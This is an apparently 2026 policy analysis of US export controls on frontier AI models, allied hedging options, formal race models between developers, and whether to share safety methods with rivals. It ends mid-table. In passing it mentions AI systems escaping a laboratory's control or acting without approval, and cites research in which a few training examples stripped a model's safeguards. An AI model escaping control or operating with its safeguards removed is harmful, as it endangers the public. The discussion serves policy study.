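ASML's most advanced machine weighs more than 150 tonnes and needs the company's engineers and spare parts to keep working. No other company makes one, so a government that wants to control it has to watch one company and a few dozen customers. Someone who steals the plans still has to find thousands of specialised suppliers and learn to work with them.

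Little of this applies to a model's weights, which a thief can copy and run without the developer's help. Several companies also make models of similar ability. Chatham House adds that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware, so a fixed limit on chips restricts models less each year. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that, unlike enriched uranium, a commercial model is a service that hundreds of millions of people depend on, so a government can't lock it away without harming them.

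Some of this leverage carries over to AI models, because hosted access resembles a machine under a service contract and a copied model still needs chips to run. Moonshot, for example, had the weights of Kimi K3 but more customers than it could serve. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a rival uses a model even if they failed to stop the rival from building it. They do little against a small group of criminals, who may need only a handful of chips and can rent them under a false name. Chatham House therefore proposes combining limits on large-scale training with checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud and limits on how much each user can use them.

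Allies have less bargaining power over access to models than over chip controls. Washington needed Dutch and Japanese help to control chipmaking machines, which helps explain why the 2024 rule mostly exempts 33 named countries. It did not need help to switch off Mythos and Fable, and the June order exempted no one. Allied governments have some influence over the chips that future American models will run on, but that influence is slow and imprecise. If the Netherlands held back ASML's machines to regain access to a model, the delay would hurt ASML and TSMC long before it hurt Anthropic.

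## How allies respond when access can be withdrawn

Allied governments can't force Washington to maintain their access to a model, but they can prepare for losing it by funding an alternative. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a cut-off, *L* the damage it would do, *s* the share of that damage the alternative would prevent, and *C* the alternative's yearly cost. The alternative is worth the money when *s* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

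Suppose, with invented figures, that an ally sees a 10 per cent yearly chance of a cut-off that would cost it $4 billion, an expected loss of $400 million a year. Running open-weight models in its own data centres would cost $100 million a year and prevent half the damage, avoiding $200 million in expected losses. Training its own frontier model would cost $5 billion a year and prevent 90 per cent of the damage, avoiding only $360 million. If the chance of a cut-off rose to 50 per cent, the data centres would prevent more losses for the same money, but the frontier model would still cost far more than it saved. For an ally that already has the data centres, the frontier model would prevent only a further 40 per cent of the damage, so it would pay for itself only if the expected loss exceeded $12.5 billion a year.

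Governments also want a fallback because it makes a threat to withdraw access less frightening, even if nobody carries out the threat. National pride matters too, as it did when Britain built its own atomic bomb.

### Galileo, a hedge against a friend

Woodward and Rogoyski think American officials should study the example of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. The American system, GPS, was free and worked well, but the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and after that it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. The EU committed to Galileo in 2002 over American objections, although the United States had never cut Europe off from GPS.

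Galileo cost about €10 billion, and its first services began only in December 2016. Taxpayers had to pay for it after private investors pulled out in 2007. The alliance between the United States and Europe survived, and in 2004 the two sides agreed to make Galileo's signals compatible with those of GPS. Ordinary phones now use both systems.

In 2007, the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would lack the feature that had degraded the civilian signal. This was a strong assurance because the government was giving up the means of breaking its promise. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to give an ally its own copy of a model's weights, but few allies can yet protect them well enough. Any other guarantee of access requires allies to trust future administrations.

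Britain's experience with Galileo shows how much cost matters when a country considers building its own alternative. After voting to leave the EU, Britain lost its role in Galileo's encrypted government signal. It planned its own satellite navigation system, at an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020. Sharing an alternative makes it cheaper for each member, but a country that leaves the group can lose access to it.

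An allied AI developer would be at a disadvantage compared with Galileo's engineers, because a frontier model loses its lead within months, while a navigation signal designed in 2002 was still useful in 2016.

### What allied governments said and did

Europeans first responded to the June order with complaints. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). At the G7 summit in France, President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on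 broadening access*).

Allies asked for access at the same summit. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that delegates spoke to Lutnick over the opening dinner about an exemption for trusted partners. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the technology's potential to be open to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports no binding result.

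Several leaders also promised to depend less on the United States. Macron said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the order showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). But the order can't have caused all of this, because about a week before Anthropic received Lutnick's letter, the European Commission had presented its plans for home-grown AI and Canada had presented its plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big developers.

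France's plans for independence rely partly on foreign money, including up to €75 billion for data centres from the Japanese investor SoftBank (Stanciuc, 2026, *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*).

In late June, with the order still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere, who expects governments to join Pax Silica, work with American companies where they can and "build around what we can't". Joining is sensible for a government that needs American chips whatever happens to its access to the models, but the EU may have given up leverage by signing before its users regained access.

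The EU never lost all access. On 1 July, the day after the controls ended, a Commission spokesperson said the EU was looking forward to more intensive talks with Anthropic about Mythos and could meanwhile use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model. Having a second American supplier helps protect the EU in a dispute with one company, but it offers little protection against the US government, which had already pressed OpenAI to limit another release.

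NATO leaders met in Ankara a week later. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected them to discuss the dispute over access only informally. In their declaration, the allies said they were building a shared military cloud and "adopting powerful AI models" (quoted in Turkey's Directorate of Communications, *NATO Summit of Heads of State and Government Declaration issued*). If those models are American, the allies will have more to lose if access is cut off again.

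Later in July the European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which aims to strengthen testing and create structured, secure ways to access advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Washington also has a reason to negotiate, because it wants allies to buy American AI. Under the American AI Exports Program, selected groups of companies can get financing, preferential export licensing and government help in winning foreign deals (GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026)). Woodward and Rogoyski want buyers to insist on enforceable guarantees of continued access in such packages, and buyers have the most influence before they sign.

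### What an ally can buy

The cheaper options make a cut-off less damaging without replacing the frontier model. The table uses rough costs from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Option | Cost | What the ally gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting open-weight or licensed models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Government and vital services keep working after a cut-off | Depends on which models it can get |
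| Adapting an open-weight model | Under $10 million per model | Better service in national languages and priority fields | Inherits the original's weaknesses |
| Pooled regional computing | The EU hopes to raise €200 billion | Larger projects than most members could afford | Imported chips, and members have to agree |
| Training a frontier model | $3 billion to $5 billion for one large cluster of chips | A supplier under its own law | Falls behind unless spending keeps growing |

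Domestic hosting is the best value for most countries. It would cover much routine security work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to patch first, but it needs a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI processors to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the model weights and regularly practise switching to them. They also suggest using two independent suppliers, preferably one in each of the two countries that produce frontier models. A Chinese hosted service is hardly a realistic second supplier for a NATO defence ministry, so the stored weights matter more there.

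Companies face the same choice on a smaller scale. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* quotes advice to treat AI models as outside dependencies, like cloud providers. A company that has never practised working without its main model won't know how large the damage *L* is until it loses the model.

Pooling resources helps allies with cost, but less with dependence. The EU plans four or five large centres with about 100,000 AI processors each, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000. The European centres will use imported chips and pay about twice the American price for electricity. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that spends heavily to leave an American cloud may therefore still need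 American hardware.

The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and has produced its own open-weight models, called Falcon. It accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips. Britain has chosen a cheaper approach. It plans to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts.

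National frontier training is the hardest option to sustain, because the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020. Cheaper hardware and better methods mean that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost under $10 million in 2026. An ally with money and engineers can therefore match an older model cheaply, but catching up with the leading models costs more every year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* also doubts that most countries seeking AI sovereignty have the capacity for it, partly because they have relied on American technology for decades.

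### Chinese models as the fallback

For now, the best open-weight models are Chinese. James Lewis of CEPA, an American think tank, argues that the June order pushed European and Asian customers to look for steadier suppliers, and that they will turn to China because Europe has little to offer. His prediction about China has since become weaker. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports. The Mistral and Amazon models give allies a fallback that doesn't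 come from China, though the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

Chinese models have spread widely even in the United States. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). In a survey of founders backed by the investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the companies that replied ran most of their AI work on open-weight models, though not necessarily Chinese ones. A trade association cited the survey while lobbying for open models, so the companies that replied may not be typical. Lewis thinks the order helped Chinese suppliers, but the House report says US companies chose Chinese models because they were inexpensive, easy to customise and performed well.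 These companies would probably have switched even without export controls.

How well open-weight models can replace closed ones depends on the task. They lag by about half a year in hacking skill, which hardly matters to an office that needs translations but does matter to a bank defending itself against an attacker with the newest model. A defender relying on Kimi K3 in July might have missed dangers that the best closed models could find. The gap could also grow if the American rule on overseas data centres slows Moonshot's releases, as the company reportedly expects, because the models that America's allies fall back on would then improve more slowly.

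Washington could also restrict the use of Chinese models directly. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering this, a group of technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta defended open-weight models in a joint statement. Woodward and Rogoyski note that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the opposite position that week. The House chairs now want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A British arms company that sells to the Pentagon might then have to stop using them for that work. US restrictions would be harder to apply to an allied ministry that used the models only at home, unless it ran them on an American company's cloud.

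China could also withdraw access to its AI. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

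Under the draft, an ally could therefore keep using weights it has already downloaded, but Beijing might refuse or delay the release of the next generation. The ally's copy would then fall further behind each month. A crisis between the United States and China would also give both governments a reason to tighten their rules, and they might do so at the same time. An ally that counts American access and Chinese open models as two separate safeguards is probably overestimating its protection.

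### More developers, or more users?

So far, allies that hedge have mainly become users of existing models. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability, and most national programmes adapt open-weight models instead. The cost comparison also favours adapting existing models, because a cheap fallback removes much of the reason to pay for an expensive one.

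Wider allied use of open-weight models adds less to the risk of catastrophe than one might expect from the number of new users, because a criminal can download Kimi K3 whether or not the Dutch government runs it. Allied use does make these models harder to restrict later, since banks and ministries will resist losing a tool they depend on. The House chairs warn that removing Chinese models from American companies would already take years. Allied use also increases the number of powerful systems running without a developer watching for misuse or for actions nobody approved, so each organisation has to do that monitoring itself.

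A new frontier developer would change the risk more. It would create another set of weights to steal and another laboratory that could lose control of a system. It would also reduce the power of the few companies and two governments that now control the strongest models. Countries that train models about a year behind the frontier fall between these cases. They add little to what criminals can already download, unless they publish a model with abilities that no open model yet has.

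The EU is the ally most likely to produce a new frontier developer. An expected loss of $12.5 billion a year, the threshold in the invented example, is less than 0.1 per cent of its economic output. If European hospitals, banks and armed forces came to depend on frontier models, another long cut-off could do enough damage to justify the spending. To build its own models, Europe would still need American chips and enough of the engineers who now work in California.

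## How a closed alliance changes the race between AI developers

A bloc that shares safety work and excludes China would affect Chinese developers as well as allied ones. Economists and political scientists study such effects with formal models in which each developer can move faster by taking less care. These models show what must be true for a bloc to make a disaster less likely, but their numbers are not forecasts, and nobody knows how to convert a six-month lead into their units.

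### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

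If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on enmity and on its lead over the second team, Δ:

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/*e*, or zero once the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

Suppose an American developer leads a Chinese one by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. If the American company chose a safety level of 0.5, the Chinese company could win by choosing just under 0.3. That would give it about a 30 per cent chance of success, worth about 0.3 to it. Losing would be worth only 0.1, because the American AI would have a 50 per cent chance of success and the Chinese company values an American success at 0.2. So the Chinese company would choose the lower safety level, and the American company would have to lower its own.

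The undercutting stops when the American company's safety has fallen to 0.25. The Chinese company would then have to cut its own safety below 0.05 to win, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than losing. The American company wins the race, with a 75 per cent chance of disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster for other leads.

| Leader's lead | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
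| 0.1 | 75% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the lead reduces the risk as much as halving the enmity. If a bloc doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but in doing so raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would stay at 50 per cent. In this model, a closed bloc therefore reduces the risk only if it increases its lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

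### More racers, better information and cheaper safety

Extra developers usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the expected gap between first and second place. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is small, teams differ little in capability, so one can win by cutting corners. In their model, with µ at 0.6 and enmity at 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 75 per cent with two teams and 88 per cent with five.

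*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It finds that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of the pool on speed and the risk rises. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it also makes that AI more dangerous depends on the number of firms.

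An alliance reduces the number of developers in the race only if some merge or drop out, and exchanging test results and incident reports doesn't cause either. Most allies have no frontier developer that could merge. If one of these allies learned enough from its partners to train its own frontier model, it would add a developer to the race.

Knowledge of rivals' progress can either help or harm. Applying the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to two teams with an enmity of 0.8 gives these chances of disaster:

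| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting corners matters more (µ = 0.6) | 63% | 78% | 75% |
| Capability matters more (µ = 4) | 0% | 7% | 19% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so danger arises when every team is weak. If capabilities are public, danger arises whenever the top two teams are close in capability. Both situations become rarer as capabilities vary more widely, but the top two teams are still more likely to be close than all the teams are to be weak, so public information is more dangerous when µ is 4.

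Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. Two states choose their safety levels as before, but the higher score no longer guarantees victory. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

In this formula only, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when *m* is 10. The chance of disaster is still one minus the winner's safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety is then more likely to win the race. In their main example, making capabilities public lowers the risk when *m* is below about 6 and raises it above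 that.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind and hurried to catch up. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Joint tests of a rival's models can keep governments from misjudging how advanced the rival is. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, which gave their governments a reason not to panic. A closed bloc can run such tests for its own members, but it leaves China to guess how far behind Chinese models are.

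*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also considers races in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then gets less benefit from its own caution, so both take less care and the risk rises. This matters for a bloc because an AI system that escaped control in a Chinese laboratory could harm everyone, even if an American company had already won.

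Allied research could also reduce the performance that developers lose by adding safety. In the basic model, each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. If it reduces performance by *p* units instead, the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*pe*). In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, a method that halves this loss for both sides raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5. If only the leader has the method, its safety rises to 0.67, because its rival has to give up more safety to overtake it.

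This calculation favours keeping safety methods inside the bloc, but the advantage is easily lost. If sharing the method with the rival lowered enmity to 0.6, the leader would again reach 0.67. The calculation also leaves out any disaster the loser might cause.

### A rival that is behind but can still win

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) shows how a longer lead can raise the risk of disaster. In its model, two states learn about a technology, moving at random through three levels of knowledge. In each period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. A version at the limit of a state's knowledge causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and a version one level below that limit does so with a smaller probability, δ₁. A state that reaches the third level can deploy without risk. The overall risk is the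 chance that some deployment causes a disaster before either state wins.

A state that is far behind has little to gain from deploying a risky AI system, so it waits. A hostile state that is close enough to have a real chance of winning deploys its most capable system despite barely understanding it. If it had caught up, it could have got the same performance from a system it understood better. A bloc that keeps such a rival slightly behind therefore makes disaster more likely than if the two were tied.

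Armstrong and colleagues get a different result because in their model the leader always wins, so a laggard that can't gain by undercutting it has no reason to take risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard can win in any period. China looks more like that laggard, since its open models trail the best American ones by months, at least in hacking. Restrictions might persuade China to stop competing for the lead if they left it several years behind, but might encourage it to take risks if they set it back a few months.

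*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives modest support to this worry. It reports that participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also reacted to how their opponents had behaved. People playing a game are weak evidence about governments, but the result shows that participants' choices did not depend only on their appetite for risk.

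Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states hold off at first if deploying the newest version carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both deploy it immediately. Research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall risk, though a much larger improvement would lower it.

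This is a reason for allies to be careful about partial fixes. But it applies less to bitter rivals, which may already be willing to deploy their most powerful systems. If they are, making those systems safer reduces the risk without changing anyone's decision to deploy.

### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two competing firms would slow down voluntarily. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

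Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no risk of disaster unless the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. While it is ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate of disaster either stays constant or rises as the firm gets further ahead. At a constant rate of 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years is about 37 per cent.

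If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, self-interest can lead them to develop AI no faster than safety knowledge allows, and permanent racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Faster safety research makes restraint more likely. Suppose racing side by side raises both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year. If safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed, the firms do better by pacing themselves once the disaster rate exceeds 10 per cent a year. At three-quarters of the maximum speed, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. Even with very fast safety research, each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

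Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Allied testing lets more governments see American companies' unreleased models, but it doesn't reveal those models to China or show the allies what Chinese companies are hiding.

Trust between firms also affects whether they stop racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which firms fear that their rival will never stop. When that fear is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Very fast monitoring removes this problem.

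Other researchers doubt that a greater danger makes rivals more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that deploying first brings such an advantage that a larger possible catastrophe does not stop the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

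Much of this disagreement is about how much winning is worth. If the winner takes nearly everything, fear of disaster does little to slow developers down. *Strategic Preemption* therefore proposes sharing the benefits of winning, as well as making developers liable for unsafe deployment. An alliance that kept all the benefits for its members would make winning more valuable and losing worse.

### The case for a bloc

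In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called for an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The alliance would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that supported the alliance. Amodei hoped that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same offer than to keep competing.

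In the terms of the race models, the entente would first lengthen the lead and later reduce enmity. The danger is greatest in between, when the rival has lost access to chips but has not yet seen any of the benefits. The plan also depends on China's leaders believing an offer from governments that are trying to gain military superiority over them.

Anthropic argued more narrowly in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and should stop giving away their advantage in computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor governments can control. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from restrictions on their access.

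The evidence for a lasting hardware lead is fairly good, though forecasts differ. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, an analysis cited by Anthropic forecasts that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In Epoch AI's figures, the gap starts much larger but narrows by 2028.

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader does so because it gains nothing from winning by a larger margin than necessary. But that margin is measured against the second-placed team, and America's leading developers are much closer to one another than to any Chinese company. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep racing among themselves, holding China back by another year might not give any of them time to be careful.

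Government could help by letting the companies slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported Amodei's call to slow development. They also report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

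A merger would deal with the domestic race more directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies that would train frontier models together. Its members could include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several European countries, along with chip companies such as Nvidia, ASML and TSMC and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

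The partners would start with a pilot project of one large group of chips in the United States, secured by the American government. If that worked, they would build larger ones and absorb the remaining private and national projects. Allies could use the resulting models over a network, or licensed organisations in each country could receive the weights under strict security. Belfield compares the scheme to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get different levels of access. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

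Belfield argues that such a partnership would have a clear lead because its members make nearly all advanced chips, and that it could use the lead to test its systems properly. He thinks it would be safer and less threatening to other countries than a purely American project, but less secure and harder to set up. That difficulty matters because a partnership that failed to absorb the existing companies would be one more competitor. His case also assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. If better methods let smaller groups catch up with much less, more competitors would remain even after the largest projects merged.

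Early access to advanced models can help allies repair their software faster even if their alliance doesn't win the AI race. An allied bank or hospital can look for flaws before criminals have a model as good. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, early access gives defenders a few months to act. Organisations that are slow to install repairs remain exposed, because attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. Chinese users of the same software also benefit from the repairs, so it is unusually hard to confine this help to a bloc, and there is little reason to want to.

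### The case against it

Leaving China out may make it race harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race and gives up safety for speed, so racing may not be in its own interest. Supporters of restrictions can answer that China has pursued an independent chip industry for decades and would compete anyway. That is probably true, but restrictions would still add to the danger if they led China to compete harder, for example by cutting testing from six months to one.

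In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman challenge the main reason for racing. People who want the United States to reach superintelligence first usually assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage. If it would, Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival about to lose has a strong motive to attack, a winner that hurried is more likely to lose control of its system, and whoever controls the system might have enough power to end democracy at home.

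They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Supporters of racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. The distinction affects what a bloc should try to achieve, because reassurance can solve a trust dilemma, while an ever longer lead may make it worse. The best reply to this argument is that neither government can yet check what the other is doing, so a government that believes it faces a trust dilemma may still decide to race.

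The rival might also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominance, starting with spying and cyberattacks and possibly ending with strikes on data centres. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it could discourage anyone from seeking a monopoly. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

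The threat of sabotage by rivals may limit how much a bloc can gain from its lead. But nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can see when the other has launched, whereas a government can't easily tell when a rival's training run has become an intolerable threat. It could attack by mistake and start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several critics of deterrence by sabotage, including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has set out changes it would need before it could deter anyone.

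Belfield thinks an allied project would reduce this danger because the United States would find it hard to plan a surprise attack without its partners noticing. The partnership could also show adversaries redacted test results and tell them when large training runs were taking place. This would reassure them somewhat, though China might regard an alliance of all its main rivals as more threatening than the United States alone. A single large site would also be an obvious target.

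An older argument holds that a clear lead keeps the peace. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces it to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who reasoned that a much stronger state has no need to fight and a weaker one would be foolish to try. The paper disputes the claim that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure. Even if Organski was right about established superiority, a bloc must first achieve it, and a rival that sees its chance disappearing has more reason to act early than one that lost it long ago.

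Shared safety methods can also speed up capability research, as training on human feedback did. They may lengthen the leader's lead as long as they stay inside the bloc, but they help the rival catch up if they leak.

The last objection is that a bloc concentrates power. Belfield answers that a bloc of several democratic governments is harder to misuse than a single government, because each member can object or leave. But he expects the American government to make the final decisions after consulting allies. An ally's threat to leave would matter only if it supplied something the United States couldn't replace. The Netherlands and Taiwan currently do, but Chicago Policy Review notes that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more the United States wants to make the same thing at home. Most other allies would be consulted but have little power, and some might respond by building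 alternatives.

### Effects on the four kinds of catastrophic risk

The table compares a closed bloc with a world where the United States does not share safety work with its allies or organise them to hold rivals back. The entry for misuse is the most certain because it depends least on how China responds. Restrictions could still increase misuse if people moved from monitored services to open-weight models. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to undermine a commercial model's safeguards.

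| Channel | Likely effect of a closed bloc | Assumption on which this depends |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by small groups | Lower risk | Allied defenders fix flaws before open-weight models catch up, and few users move to unmonitored models |
| Loss of control | Lower inside the bloc, the same or higher outside it | American developers spend their lead on safety instead of racing one another, while China gets no help with safety and feels more pressure to hurry |
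| Conflict between states | Higher risk | China sees the bloc's lead as a threat and doesn't believe offers to share the benefits |
| Concentration of power | Higher risk, though lower than with a single American project | The bloc really does keep frontier models in fewer hands, and some allies can withhold something the United States needs |

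## Sharing safety knowledge with rivals

A bloc of allies can keep its models from China and still tell Chinese developers how to make their own models safer, which would protect the allies too. The United States faced a similar choice over devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and it shared them with some countries but refused others.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. American engineers developed PALs around 1960, after members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. Early PALs were little more than combination locks. Later ones take codes of up to 12 digits, disable the weapon after several wrong attempts, and are so deep inside it that a thief would have to rebuild the weapon to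 bypass them.

A lock on a Soviet bomb also protected Americans, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), in a public speech meant partly for Moscow. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States was able to share basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s because the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

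They take this explanation from Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, whose 2024 study *Keep your enemies safer* starts from a puzzle. Both sides gain if a rival's weapons are less likely to go off by accident, so governments should want to share safety devices. Yet the United States helped the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War and later refused Pakistan, then a partner against terrorism, so hostility alone can't explain these decisions.

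Ding answers that much depends on how complicated the device is. If it is simple, the rival's engineers can build their own version from a description of the principle, and neither side has to see the other's weapons. A complex device has to fit a particular weapon, and building one takes practical know-how that is hard to write down, so the two sides' engineers have to work closely together. The helper may reveal its own designs, and the recipient may fear that the helper will learn how to disable its weapons. Such transfers need scientists who have worked together long enough to trust one another and to know what they can safely discuss.

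| Recipient | What the United States did | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|
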